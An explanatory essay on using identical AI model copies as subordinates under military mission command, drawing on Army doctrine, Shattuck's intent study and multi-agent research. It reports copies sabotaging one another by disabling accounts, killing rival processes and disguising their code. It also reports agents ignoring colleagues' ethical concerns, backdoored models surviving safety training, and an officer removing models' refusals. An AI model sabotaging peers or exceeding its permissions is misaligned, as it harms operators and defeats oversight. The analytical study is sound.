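# Identical AI copies as subordinates under mission command

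## Mission command and copies of a model

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to act. Armies developed this method for human officers, who attend the same schools and read the same doctrine but remain different people. With artificial intelligence (AI), an operator can use many copies of one trained model as subordinates. Whether the copies would serve well under mission command depends on what the method demands of subordinates and how much the copies have in common.

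### What the method asks of subordinates

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines mission command as the Army's approach to command and control, which lets subordinates make decisions and leaves execution to lower levels as far as is "appropriate to the situation". Command and control is the broader activity in which a properly appointed commander exercises authority and direction over forces. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explained in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had for some years used "mission command" for a philosophy, a group of staff tasks and the supporting information systems, and that the new edition restored "command and control" as the term for the broader activity. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) describes mission command more simply, with commanders directing "what" and "why" and subordinates devising "how".

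Mission command descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. Reformers developed it after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, and Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, made it a habit of the officer corps.

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) lists the same seven, so the list has not changed.

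Competence is the ability to carry out assigned tasks to standard, and commanders assess it continually because it determines how much they can delegate. Mutual trust is the confidence of commanders, subordinates and partners in one another's reliability and skill. The Army expects trust to grow slowly through shared experience, but a common background, education and grasp of doctrine can give officers a basic trust in a unit they have never worked with, until events prove them wrong. Shared understanding likewise begins with doctrine and schooling, which supply a common professional language and approach to operations. The Army regards this understanding as perishable, so it tells commanders to keep talking with their subordinates about the situation. People who share a view of the problem may still choose different solutions, and the Army puts agreement on the outcome above agreement on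 the method.

The commander's intent states an operation's purpose and desired end state. It guides subordinates when the plan fails and sets the limits within which they may improvise. The Army wants commanders to write it personally, in a brief paragraph at most, and plainly enough that soldiers two levels of command down can remember it. A mission order states the result the commander wants but not how to achieve it, and should leave out whatever standing procedures already cover.

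The Army's model of such an order is a letter Ulysses S. Grant sent William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and to push into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources. He left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman replied within a week with his plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

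Initiative is action that a subordinate takes without orders, within the commander's intent. Disciplined initiative means following the order until it no longer suits the situation, then acting and reporting as soon as possible. The Army makes this a duty, so a subordinate who sees that the order no longer serves its purpose and does nothing has failed. Accepting risk is largely the commander's role. He can delegate authority, but he remains responsible for what his subordinates do with it, and the Army expects him to support them when they make honest mistakes in training so that they will dare to act in combat.

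Mission command does not require a commander to use loose control all the time. The Army advises tighter control where several units must act in close timing, as in an air assault or a river crossing under threat, and looser control in a pursuit. It also lists training, trust and shared understanding among the factors that should determine how much control to use. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argued that an earlier edition of the Army's doctrine treated delegation as the best way to command in general. They pointed out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, a small infantry formation, worked only because nobody inside them made independent decisions. In its 2019 definition, the Army concedes part of their point with the words "appropriate to the situation".

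### Why commanders delegate at all

Moltke held that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The Army reasons similarly that a route may turn out to be impassable, a unit may use up its supplies too fast, or the enemy may do something nobody foresaw. No single person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with them all. Communications also fail, and even when they work, the subordinate on the spot often understands the situation better.

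Hill and Niemi base their case for delegation on several premises. Opponents in war adapt to each other, so every plan is provisional. The two sides also compete to decide faster. Knowledge of what is happening becomes less complete as it passes up the chain of command, so a higher headquarters must either decide on worse information or spend time rebuilding what the local commander already knows. Delegation avoids both problems.

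The U.S. Air Force gives an example of the second drawback. On 12 March 1994 French troops of the United Nations force near Bihac, in Bosnia, came under heavy Serb artillery fire. Two attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but the UN official whose permission they needed took several hours to decide while he sought a political settlement. Many French soldiers were injured during the delay. When he gave approval at midnight on the 13th, bad weather and trouble finding the targets again ended the mission. The Air Force presents this as a failure to delegate. The example is not clear-cut, because an air strike on Serb guns would have had political consequences that a pilot was badly placed to judge, and Hill and Niemi count strategic risk among the reasons to keep a decision at a high level.

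Hill and Niemi mainly object to the premise that the person on the spot knows more than headquarters. Sensors and data links now give headquarters information about much of the battlefield, including radio emissions that a soldier at the front cannot perceive, so the soldier may know less than someone far behind. If Hill and Niemi are right, the argument for delegation is weaker wherever the links hold and headquarters has time to use the information. The argument is still strong when the links break, and a capable enemy will try to break them.

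### An order whose task has become impossible

Suppose that a company of about a hundred soldiers receives this order:

> Second Company: seize the road bridge at the mill by 0600 and hold it until noon. Purpose: the field hospital at the harbour needs the morning to load its patients onto ships. End state: at noon the ships have sailed, and no enemy vehicle has reached the coast road.

The company arrives at 0540 and finds that a flood has carried the bridge away. An enemy column is driving towards a ford three kilometres upstream, and the radio is dead. If the order had stopped after its first sentence, the company commander would have no bridge to seize and no way to ask for another task. But he knows from the rest of the order that the bridge mattered because it was the enemy's way to the coast road. The enemy can now use the ford instead, so he marches there. It follows from this purpose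 that he may leave once the ships are at sea, and that he should not chase the enemy across the river.

It does not pick out one right action, though. He could also let the column cross and stop it further on, where the coast road runs through a narrow cutting. Either choice might serve the hospital equally well, but they differ a great deal for everybody else. Third Company may already be in the cutting, with orders to fire on anything that comes from the river. The artillery may have planned to shell the ford at 0630 on the assumption that only the enemy would be there, so a sensible decision to stop the column at the ford could put the company there under its own side's shells.

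### Initiative that others can predict

The U.S. Army asks a subordinate to weigh two things before he departs from the plan: whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the rest of the operation. If there is time, he should first tell his commander what he means to do. If there is not, he should act, and neighbouring commanders then have to work out for themselves where he has gone. The Army relies on these commanders to trust his judgement enough to fit their own movements to his without detailed instructions from above. That trust is of little use unless they can also predict what he will do. One can measure how often a subordinate, human or machine, does what his commander expected.

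*Theater Commander* (Shamir, 2025) places the Sinai campaign of 1956 in the context of the colonial powers' retreat, with Britain and France siding with Israel to protect their interests in the region. Moshe Dayan, who led the Israeli armed forces in the campaign, described how he gave orders. He could point to the Suez Canal on a map, name it as the target, show the unit its axis of advance, forbid requests for more men or vehicles during the fighting, and demand arrival within 48 hours. Analysts called the Israeli style of those decades "optional control", according to *The rise and decline of 'optional control' in the IDF*, an article on the Israel Defense Forces.

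Such orders gave a purpose, a direction and a deadline, and left the brigade commanders, who each led some thousands of soldiers, almost complete freedom. The commanders did not coordinate their movements, and once a whole brigade stood and watched while two others fought to take an objective. Dayan had given up almost all his means of intervening, and he later saw this as his mistake. He wrote that with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, the army's capacity for misadventure was "limitless". A review of his diary in Time adds that Israeli gunners once knocked out eight of their own tanks in five minutes, but the tanks were unmarked, and markings might have prevented the accident under any style of command. The idle brigade is better evidence about the style of command, because its commander knew the goal of the campaign, yet neither that goal nor anything else in his orders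 settled whether he should join his neighbours' fight.

Dayan's army won, and nobody can know how it would have done under tighter orders. But the Air Force warns more generally that giving more authority than the mission requires can make operations chaotic and uncoordinated.

Hill and Niemi attribute the difficulty to the subordinates. Bees and starlings coordinate without a commander because their rules are simple and every animal is about equally able to follow them. The rules of war are complicated, and officers vary widely in ability, though most are neither brilliant nor foolish. Officers with the same freedom will therefore understand their situations differently and act differently. Hill and Niemi add that this variety is welcome when the standard approach has stopped working and somebody needs to find a new one. Copies of one AI model appear to remove this variety, which makes them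 attractive as subordinates.

### Weights, context and sampling

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that continue a text. Given some text, the program computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first on an enormous quantity of text and then through many exercises and corrections, until the program's continuations are useful. The developer then keeps the weights fixed. Here, a model is an AI system defined by its weights.

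A copy is one running instance of a model. It has the same weights as the other copies but its own context, which is what makes it a separate copy. Subordinates don't each need their own file of weights, because one set in a data centre's memory commonly serves many contexts at once.

A copy's context is all the text it has in front of it when it acts, including orders, messages, files and the record of its own work. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so after a copy has directed a company for a week, anything the week added is in its context or in files it can open. Contexts have a maximum length, so during a long operation some of the text has to be dropped or summarized. A careless summary may keep the task about the bridge but omit the sentence about the hospital.

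A language model produces text by sampling, which means choosing at random among likely next words. Suppose a copy in charge of Second Company is about to name its destination, and the model gives "ford" a probability of 70 per cent and "cutting" 30 per cent. Of ten copies with the same context, about seven would go to the ford and three to the cutting. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at its lowest value the program always picks the most likely word. Each new word joins the context and affects the probabilities of the next. Because models usually write out some reasoning before they commit to an action, two copies can diverge well before either names a destination.

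A model on its own only produces text. To serve as a subordinate, it needs software that engineers often call a scaffold or harness. This software puts the order into the context and runs the model. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as reading a drone's camera or sending a message, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done or a limit is reached. The software can also save notes to a file and load them later, so the copy can keep information for longer than its context allows. It also determines what the copy may do without a person's approval.

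Two copies of one model therefore compare as follows.

| Part of the subordinate | Between two copies |
|---|---|
| Weights | The same |
| Trained knowledge and dispositions | The same, because the weights hold them |
| Context | The same only until one copy receives something that the other does not |
| Random draws in sampling | Separate for each copy |
| Tools, memory files and permissions | The same only if the operator sets them up alike |
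| Later training | Changes the weights, and so produces a different model |

A disposition here is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, such as attacking early or asking for confirmation. Copies of a model share their dispositions in the sense that, given the same context, they assign the same probabilities to what comes next, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They can still behave differently in the field if their contexts differ. A copy instructed to command a company will produce quite different work from one instructed to look for flaws in the company's plan, though both have the same weights. No two officers are identical in this sense, even after the same academy, because they share a curriculum but have different brains.

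Later training is the easiest of these differences to overlook, because the model may keep the same name. An operator might train one copy further on mountain terrain and another on river crossings. A developer might release an improved version halfway through an operation, leaving half the force on the old weights. Engineers also often round a model's weights to fewer digits to fit it onto a vehicle's processor, and the rounded model behaves much like the original but is not identical to it.

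Even when copies have identical weights, their contexts diverge almost at once. Suppose Second and Third Company each have a copy of the same model, and both copies receive the order about the bridge. At 0540 the loss of the bridge enters one copy's context. The radio is dead, so the other copy receives no report of it, and its plan for the cutting still places Second Company at the mill.

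## The case for identical copies as subordinates

With the radio dead, the copy that leads Third Company cannot ask where Second Company is. But once it learns that the bridge has gone, perhaps from the height of the river, it can work out where it would go itself with Second Company's order and no bridge. A human officer could make the same guess about a colleague, with less reason to rely on it. The case for copies as subordinates builds on this advantage and has four steps:

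1. Mission command works as far as subordinates share doctrine and training and their commander can predict how they will use their initiative.
2. Copies of one model share doctrine and training almost completely, because the weights hold both.
3. A commander can predict the initiative of subordinates who share doctrine and training so completely.
4. A commander can therefore lead copies with few orders and little communication.

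A human commander usually attended the same schools as his subordinates, so it is easy to overlook that his ability to predict them depends partly on sharing their training. Identical AI copies share their training with one another, but they share it with their commander only if the commander is also a copy.

### What armies spend and what copying supplies

Armies develop each officer's competence separately, through schools, repeated exercises, a succession of postings and private study, and start again when he retires. A developer pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that spreading this cost over thousands of copies would justify far deeper expertise than any firm could buy for one employee. Assessment also takes less work, because a test of one copy is a test of every copy with the same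 set-up. The commander still needs the right tests, because a model's performance can be uneven. Cody Nichols (2026) notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who used the first result to predict the second would misjudge every copy under his command.

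Trust takes armies the most time to build, and the U.S. Army says there are few shortcuts to it. Copying offers one, since whatever the commander has seen one copy do is evidence about the others, including a replacement that started a minute ago. But subordinates must also develop trust in their commanders, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which compares the principles of mission command across Western armed forces. An officer needs that trust partly because a failed initiative could end his career, a risk a copy doesn't face.

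Armies build shared understanding through schooling and then constant talk. Copying an AI gives every copy the same doctrine in full. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the values and conduct it wants from them. The document states that its content directly shapes the models' behaviour. But copying cannot replace the talk, because it puts nothing about the current situation into a copy's context.

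Members of an army unit also practice working together, in addition to receiving the same training. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI identity, draws an analogy with split-brain patients, whose two cerebral hemispheres have lost their main connection. The hemispheres still largely cooperate, which the essay attributes to each having learned over a lifetime to predict the other. Copies of a model might do the same if the developer had trained them on joint tasks. If the developer trained the model only to work alone, its copies have the same training but no practice working together.

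Using copies does little to reduce the work of preparing the commander's intent. Somebody must still decide what the operation is for, and the Australian Defence Force, which *Meaningful Human Command* quotes, holds that mission command is impossible without a stated intent. The U.S. Army prefers commanders to deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask questions. With copies, a commander could give one of them a draft, see how it interprets the order, and revise the draft before the rest receive it. The copies could also do more than follow orders. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes agents (language models equipped with tools and memory) that can combine a drone observation, an intelligence report and a transcript of the commander's spoken intent into one picture. They can also set their own sub-goals and decide when to consult a human.

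Mission orders require commanders to show restraint, which armies find hard to teach. Before the 2019 revision of the doctrine, General Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Senior leaders said mandatory training took away junior leaders' chances to lead. A commander who meddles with human subordinates may well meddle with copies too, since copies answer instantly and never resent the interference.

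Armies encourage initiative by forgiving honest mistakes in training. With AI copies, the developer and operator set the level of initiative for every copy at once, through the model's training and the permissions in its software. They may allow too little or too much. Nichols complains that vendors train models to refuse certain requests, either to protect themselves from liability or to follow a foreign government's rules. He removes these refusals from the models he runs, and because the procedure is imprecise, he tests the models again before using them. Other models have too little restraint. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that an agent may take an instruction literally and pursue it at the expense of things its user obviously also cares about.

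Copying does not help a commander accept risk, and may make it harder. Human subordinates answer to the commander for how they use their authority. Nichols observes that a failed agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so whoever fielded it also bears the share of responsibility a human subordinate would have carried. However, an operator can replace a lost copy at once. For missions where the enemy may capture the hardware, Nichols advises sending a model whose loss would be acceptable.

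### Where the argument comes from

The idea of an expendable soldier with guaranteed loyalties is older than today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's mental work. An owner could save an emulation's state and run any number of copies from it. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

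Shulman also described how to produce members with reliable motives. The owner saves one emulation and puts copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. If the copies pass, the saved state is known to be loyal, and every later copy starts with the same loyalties. Experience might change a copy's values, so each copy works for a short time before a fresh one replaces it. Shulman thought this could staff an "ideologically uniform military", along with a bureaucracy and a police force. He saw that such a force could protect a liberal constitution as easily as it could make a tyranny permanent.

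Shulman illustrated the military advantage with two powers, one made up of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. Each could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for the individuals, but the superorganisms could rebuild their numbers from saved states, so to them it would be no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of copies.

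However, the method of fresh copies fits mission command badly because it throws away the local knowledge that justifies delegation. If an operator resets Second Company's copy to its saved state at noon, the copy loses whatever it learned about the river that morning, along with any change in its values. Shulman allowed for saving a new state after a copy had learned what a job required, but that state would also contain any drift that came with the learning. The operator of a language model faces a similar choice, since clearing a copy's context restores its original dispositions but erases its knowledge of the situation.

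The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His central objection was that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Dayan's idle brigade, which wanted the same victory as its neighbours, is an example. Hanson also expected values to drift as copies adapted to different local conditions, and thought that finding and removing the differences could be expensive. An owner who prevented drift by using only short-lived copies of one emulation would lose innovation, and the emulation that was best on average might be worse at each job than a specialist. In Hanson's view, property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman hoped for. He later added that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would coordinate "a bit better", but he saw no reason to expect much more than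 that on a larger scale.

Copies of a person might also grow less altruistic towards one another as their experiences diverged. A copy that gave something up for another would remember the loss but not experience the benefit, so ordinary learning would teach it to stop. Two copies could agree on every political question and still each want the same money for themselves. Identical twins are unusually generous to each other, but they are not selfless. This worry is weaker for a language model with fixed weights, because past sacrifices could affect it only through its context. The worry would be stronger if developers let copies keep learning in the field.

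Patel's essay moved the argument from emulations to descendants of language models that could do almost anything a person can. He imagined an AI version of Google's chief executive, with copies of it replacing all 30,000 middle managers. He claimed that the firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when a person or firm (the principal) delegates work to somebody with different aims or better information (the agent). He also claimed that copies would pass their internal representations directly to one another, with "approximately no miscommunication". He gave a 25 per cent chance that real firms would look roughly like this.

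Patel's essay strongly supports the idea that copies can work as one organization, but it gives much less support to the conclusion that they need little communication. The copies in his firm coordinate by communicating a great deal. The central AI absorbs what every copy has seen, and he predicts more micromanagement than any human executive could attempt. This is in effect detailed command with a perfect network. Mission command is meant for when the network fails and a copy cannot send its internal state to anybody.

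Nichols makes the military case most directly. He is a major and cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, writing in his own name. Since 2023 he has run dozens of AI agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his basement. The agents find and buy underpriced AI hardware within an intent he has written, without waiting for him. He argues that the Department of Defense should treat agents as subordinates rather than tools. He says commanders should learn what a model can do from its results on real tasks, write the intent to fit, and build trust by watching it work while cut off. He wants units to hold the model weights themselves, because an enemy can break the link to a vendor's data centre and a political dispute can end the contract before any fighting starts.

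Nichols proposes giving half a dozen officers their own units for a year, each with ten humans and agents in all the remaining positions. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. His experience shows that an officer can express intent to agents and refine it after failures, but he gives no failure rates and only he audits the results. As he acknowledges, a wrong decision costs him money, whereas the department's agents could get people killed.

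### Whether copies cooperate with one another

Shulman's superorganism depends on members who put the group first. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They had nine language models play a single round, and eight defected essentially every time. They then gave each model a score from 0 to 100 per cent for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 and in none at higher scores. This pattern is odd and rests on ten trials per score.

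The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest and had little loyalty to each other. They reasoned that if the other player was bound to make the same choice, cooperating would give them a higher payoff. Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theory. Let *b* be the probability a player assigns to another player matching any change in its action. If *b* is 0, the theory reduces to ordinary game theory, where each player decides alone. If *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and the only stable common choice is the one that is best for all of them.

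Between these extremes the guarantee weakens as the group grows. For *n* players, a stable common choice can fall short of the best one by at most a fraction 1 − *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the range between a player's best and worst payoffs. With *b* at 0.95, that is 5 per cent for two copies and about 37 per cent for ten. This is the worst case, and Kundu and colleagues show that in some games the loss need not occur. But they define exact copies as having the same base model, weight rounding, surrounding software and instructions. Second and Third Company have different tasks and therefore different instructions, so under mission command the copies will almost never be exact in this sense.

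Copies do not always cooperate more when told that they are dealing with copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of one model play a twenty-round game. Each player received ten points a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. In half the games, the copies were told that the other players were the same model, and in the other half that they were other AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if told the others were copies. Llama 4 Maverick, when instructed to be selfish, stopped contributing earlier and gave less if told the others were copies. For GPT-4o the difference was not statistically significant. Long and Teplica call the game a toy setting and warn against generalizing from it.

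How cooperative the copies are depends a good deal on who trained them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperation rates of 25 models ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69 to 72 per cent of choices and Google's in 8 to 57 per cent. The high rate for Anthropic's models contrasts with Claude Haiku's defections in the single-round game, so cooperativeness seems to vary with the situation as well as the developer. All copies of a model may have the same tendency, but a commander cannot assume it is helpful.

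Anthropic's researchers ran the experiment closest to the problem a force would face. They had three copies of one model rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Over four hours the copies treated interference with their work as deliberate and began to sabotage one another by disabling accounts, running scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and disguising their own code as another copy's work. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

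The experimenters caused this conflict by giving contradictory orders, which a competent headquarters would try to avoid. But orders do contradict each other in war, and units do meet friendly forces unexpectedly. Identical dispositions made the conflict worse, since all three copies tended to finish the job and refused to give way. The truces came about when copies managed to tell one another their orders. The best results therefore depended on communication, which the force could largely do without if the argument for copies were right.

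### A human commander

Suppose the human general commanding the operation expects Second Company to fall back to the cutting if it loses the bridge, so he plans artillery fire on the ford at 0630. Suppose also that all ten copies in his force, given Second Company's order and the flood, would choose the ford. The agreement rate, the probability that two agents choosing separately give the same answer, is 100 percent. But the match rate, the share of cases in which a subordinate does what the commander expected, is zero, and the general's artillery shells his own company.

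Still, uniformity makes it easier for the general to learn how his subordinates behave. He would have to get to know ten human officers separately, because knowing one would help him only a little with the next. With ten copies, he can run exercises with one or two, notice that they go for the ford, and change his expectations, his orders or his fire plan for the whole force. On this view, a human commander still has to learn how copies behave, but it takes less work. He would have to repeat much of that work whenever the developer released a new version.

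The doctrine the officer would be learning belongs to the model's developer. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how its models should behave and says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Copies of such a model would therefore, so far as the training succeeded, put the developer's values ahead of their commander's orders. That may be good if his orders are unlawful, but it is a problem if the developer did not foresee the situation he faces. Nichols proposes that military engineers adjust models to the law of war and to particular missions, and that officials certify the result before any unit receives it.

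Shared doctrine can also be wrong. The U.S. Army's loose use of the term "mission command" before 2019 left different groups of leaders with different expectations. That was a nuisance, but it also meant that the whole force never shared a single misreading. Copies of a model would all share the same misreading, and none would be likely to question it. Hill and Niemi's point that variety is valuable when a standard approach stops working applies fully here.

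Nichols, though enthusiastic, gives a similar warning. He cites work by Anthropic researchers, who trained models with hidden behaviour that survived later safety training. He writes that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, but an agent's can, because its fellow subordinates may run on the same weights. He also sees a remedy in the shared weights, because engineers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them. That depends on finding the flaw before an enemy does. Nichols would use foreign-made models only where a single failure is survivable.

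### A copy as commander

The argument that shared training makes subordinates predictable looks much stronger when the commander is itself a copy. The commander can predict a subordinate by working out what it would do in the subordinate's place, because both rely on the same weights to judge what would be a sensible response to, say, a lost bridge. Patel describes a firm of this type, with one mind, in his phrase, articulating a single thesis through all its managers.

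But a commander needs to know the subordinate's situation. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that a supervising agent and its sub-agents hold different information even when all of them are AI systems. Each sub-agent sees task material that the supervisor does not, and the supervisor usually sees a report of the work instead of the reasoning behind it. They consider this difference harmless as long as aims are aligned and reports are truthful. If aims diverge, the result is agency loss, the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

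They separate two problems that Patel treats as one. In the first, which economists call adverse selection, the principal does not know what sort of agent it has hired. Copying reduces this problem because tests of one copy inform the principal about all of them. In the second, moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does after receiving the task. Identical weights do not make those actions visible. If Second Company had moved and the radio was dead, the commander would have to guess where it was, even if the copies were perfectly aligned.

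Roles also matter, since a copy in overall command and a copy leading a company work under different instructions. In another Anthropic experiment, on consultancy tasks, agents with narrow roles such as web search or financial projections focused on their own jobs and lost sight of the overall problem. Some ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. A single agent doing the whole job almost always considered the ethical issues. A copy that would weigh the field hospital's needs as overall commander might give them less weight as a company commander after a morning of orders about roads and ammunition.

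Giving one copy the title of commander has so far achieved little. In separate Anthropic work on groups of agents, swarms of up to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game. Some swarms had a chief executive agent that assigned work to all the others, some had prescribed teams, and some organized themselves. The arrangement made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. The newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, as two companies avoid shooting each other by staying in separate sectors. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a good deal of shared work with few abandoned contributions. These results are for software, where a bad merge wastes an hour, and the differences between successive models suggest that the results will soon be out of date.

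For the U.S. Army, command belongs to an individual person. Even if an excellent copy directs the companies, a human above it still has to state an intent for the operation and predict how the copy will use its freedom. Patel concedes a similar problem in his firm, where he expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything, and the human shareholders, who would know as little as they do today.

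## Testing whether subordinates act on the commander's intent

Armies have long assumed that subordinates with good training and a clear statement of intent will do the right thing when the plan fails, but few people have tested this. In 2000, Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at the U.S. Military Academy, published an experiment that tested it. It provides a human match rate to compare with that of AI copies, and with some changes its design would work for copies too.

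### Four battalions and 32 episodes

Four active-duty U.S. Army battalions took part: two tank battalions, one mechanized infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The scenario came from the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground in the Californian desert. The commander and his staff had a week to turn the brigade order into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

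An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies' specific task, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. The flood that carried away Second Company's bridge would be an example. In the other, the companies finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's intent contained enough to guide their response.

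Each battalion commander read two reports and described how he expected his company commanders to respond to each one. The company commanders gave their own responses, and the battalion commander judged whether they matched what he expected. The four battalions had four company commanders each, making 32 episodes in total. The battalion commanders judged 17 of these (53 per cent) to be matches.

Shattuck also gave a stricter count. In three of the 17 episodes, the company commander misread his information and took the expected action by accident. In three others, his action differed substantially from the one his superior had described, but the superior accepted it because the officer was thinking "along the right lines". Without these six episodes, the match rate falls to 11 in 32, or 34 per cent. The strict count is the better guide for a commander who has to plan around his subordinates.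 An accidental match is no evidence that the next action will match, and the gunners who plan to shell the ford need to know where the company is, even if its commander's thinking is sound.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no link between time served and matching. This is surprising if, as the Army holds, trust and understanding grow through shared experience. But 16 officers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

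All these officers belonged to one army with one doctrine, had weeks to study the order, and answered on paper with no enemy in front of them. They might have done worse in combat, though real company commanders can often ask questions, and the ones in Shattuck's study could not. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, point out that air traffic control and nuclear power plants work similarly, with a distant supervisor providing plans and procedures that people on the spot have to adapt to conditions he did not foresee.

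### Which failures shared training would remove

The company commanders who matched their commander's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and intent in the battalion order and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match it generally did not refer to the intent. Shattuck lists several other weaknesses but does not say how often each occurred, so his figures don't show how many of the failures better training would have prevented.

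Some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay", which in military use means giving up ground slowly to gain time. Shared training should almost entirely remove such disagreements between copies of a model, because they have learned the same meanings. A human commander may still mean something else by a term, because the model learned it from the manuals of several armies and from ordinary speech. He can prevent misunderstanding by defining the term in his order.

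A high match rate doesn't show that the subordinates' tactics are good. One officer responded to a report by moving his company to a new position, although he didn't have time and the enemy would have struck his flank on the way. Shared training gives every copy the same tactical skill, but that skill may be poor. If a model underestimates how long a company needs to move, all its copies probably will too. A copy in command would then expect the bad move, so the match rate would still be high.

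Some officers knew the status of enemy units but did not consider it when assessing the battle. AI copies may make the same mistake despite their shared training, because avoiding it depends on how well each copy uses the information in its context. Other officers kept to their assigned task when a major event in a neighbouring area endangered the larger aim, or refused to act until they had more information. Rigid obedience and waiting for certainty are dispositions, so copies of a model that has them will all share them.

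The commander can also be at fault. Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes a long one by a brigade commander who was proud of it, although most of it told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied that if the battalion got this wrong, a neighbouring task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this reply stated the intent more clearly than the written version.

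### Proposals to put machines under mission command

Several writers want to apply mission command to machines, though none has tested subordinates as Shattuck did. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes to replace "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, with a relationship in which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent. It gives the usual reasons for delegating, which are that links break and events move fast. The proposal rests partly on Bunker's (2020) assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Bunker concludes that competence and risk acceptance do, but mutual trust does not, because a commander may gain confidence in a machine but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Bunker's answer is "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. These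 four are the principles that Shattuck's design could test.

*Meaningful Human Command* also describes Devitt's earlier (2023) idea of "advanced control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. A commander would decide beforehand which actions a machine may take in a range of scenarios. This could work well when somebody has foreseen the situation, but mission command exists mainly for situations that nobody foresaw.

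*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on delegation more generally, borrows from management theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutinizing them. The paper argues that in current AI systems this zone includes almost any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them objecting. It also warns that a more capable delegator may assume the subordinate knows things it doesn't and leave them out of the request. It proposes building agents that notice when an apparently harmless request is ambiguous in its context, and then question it or ask a human. Second Company could not have done this because its radio was dead.

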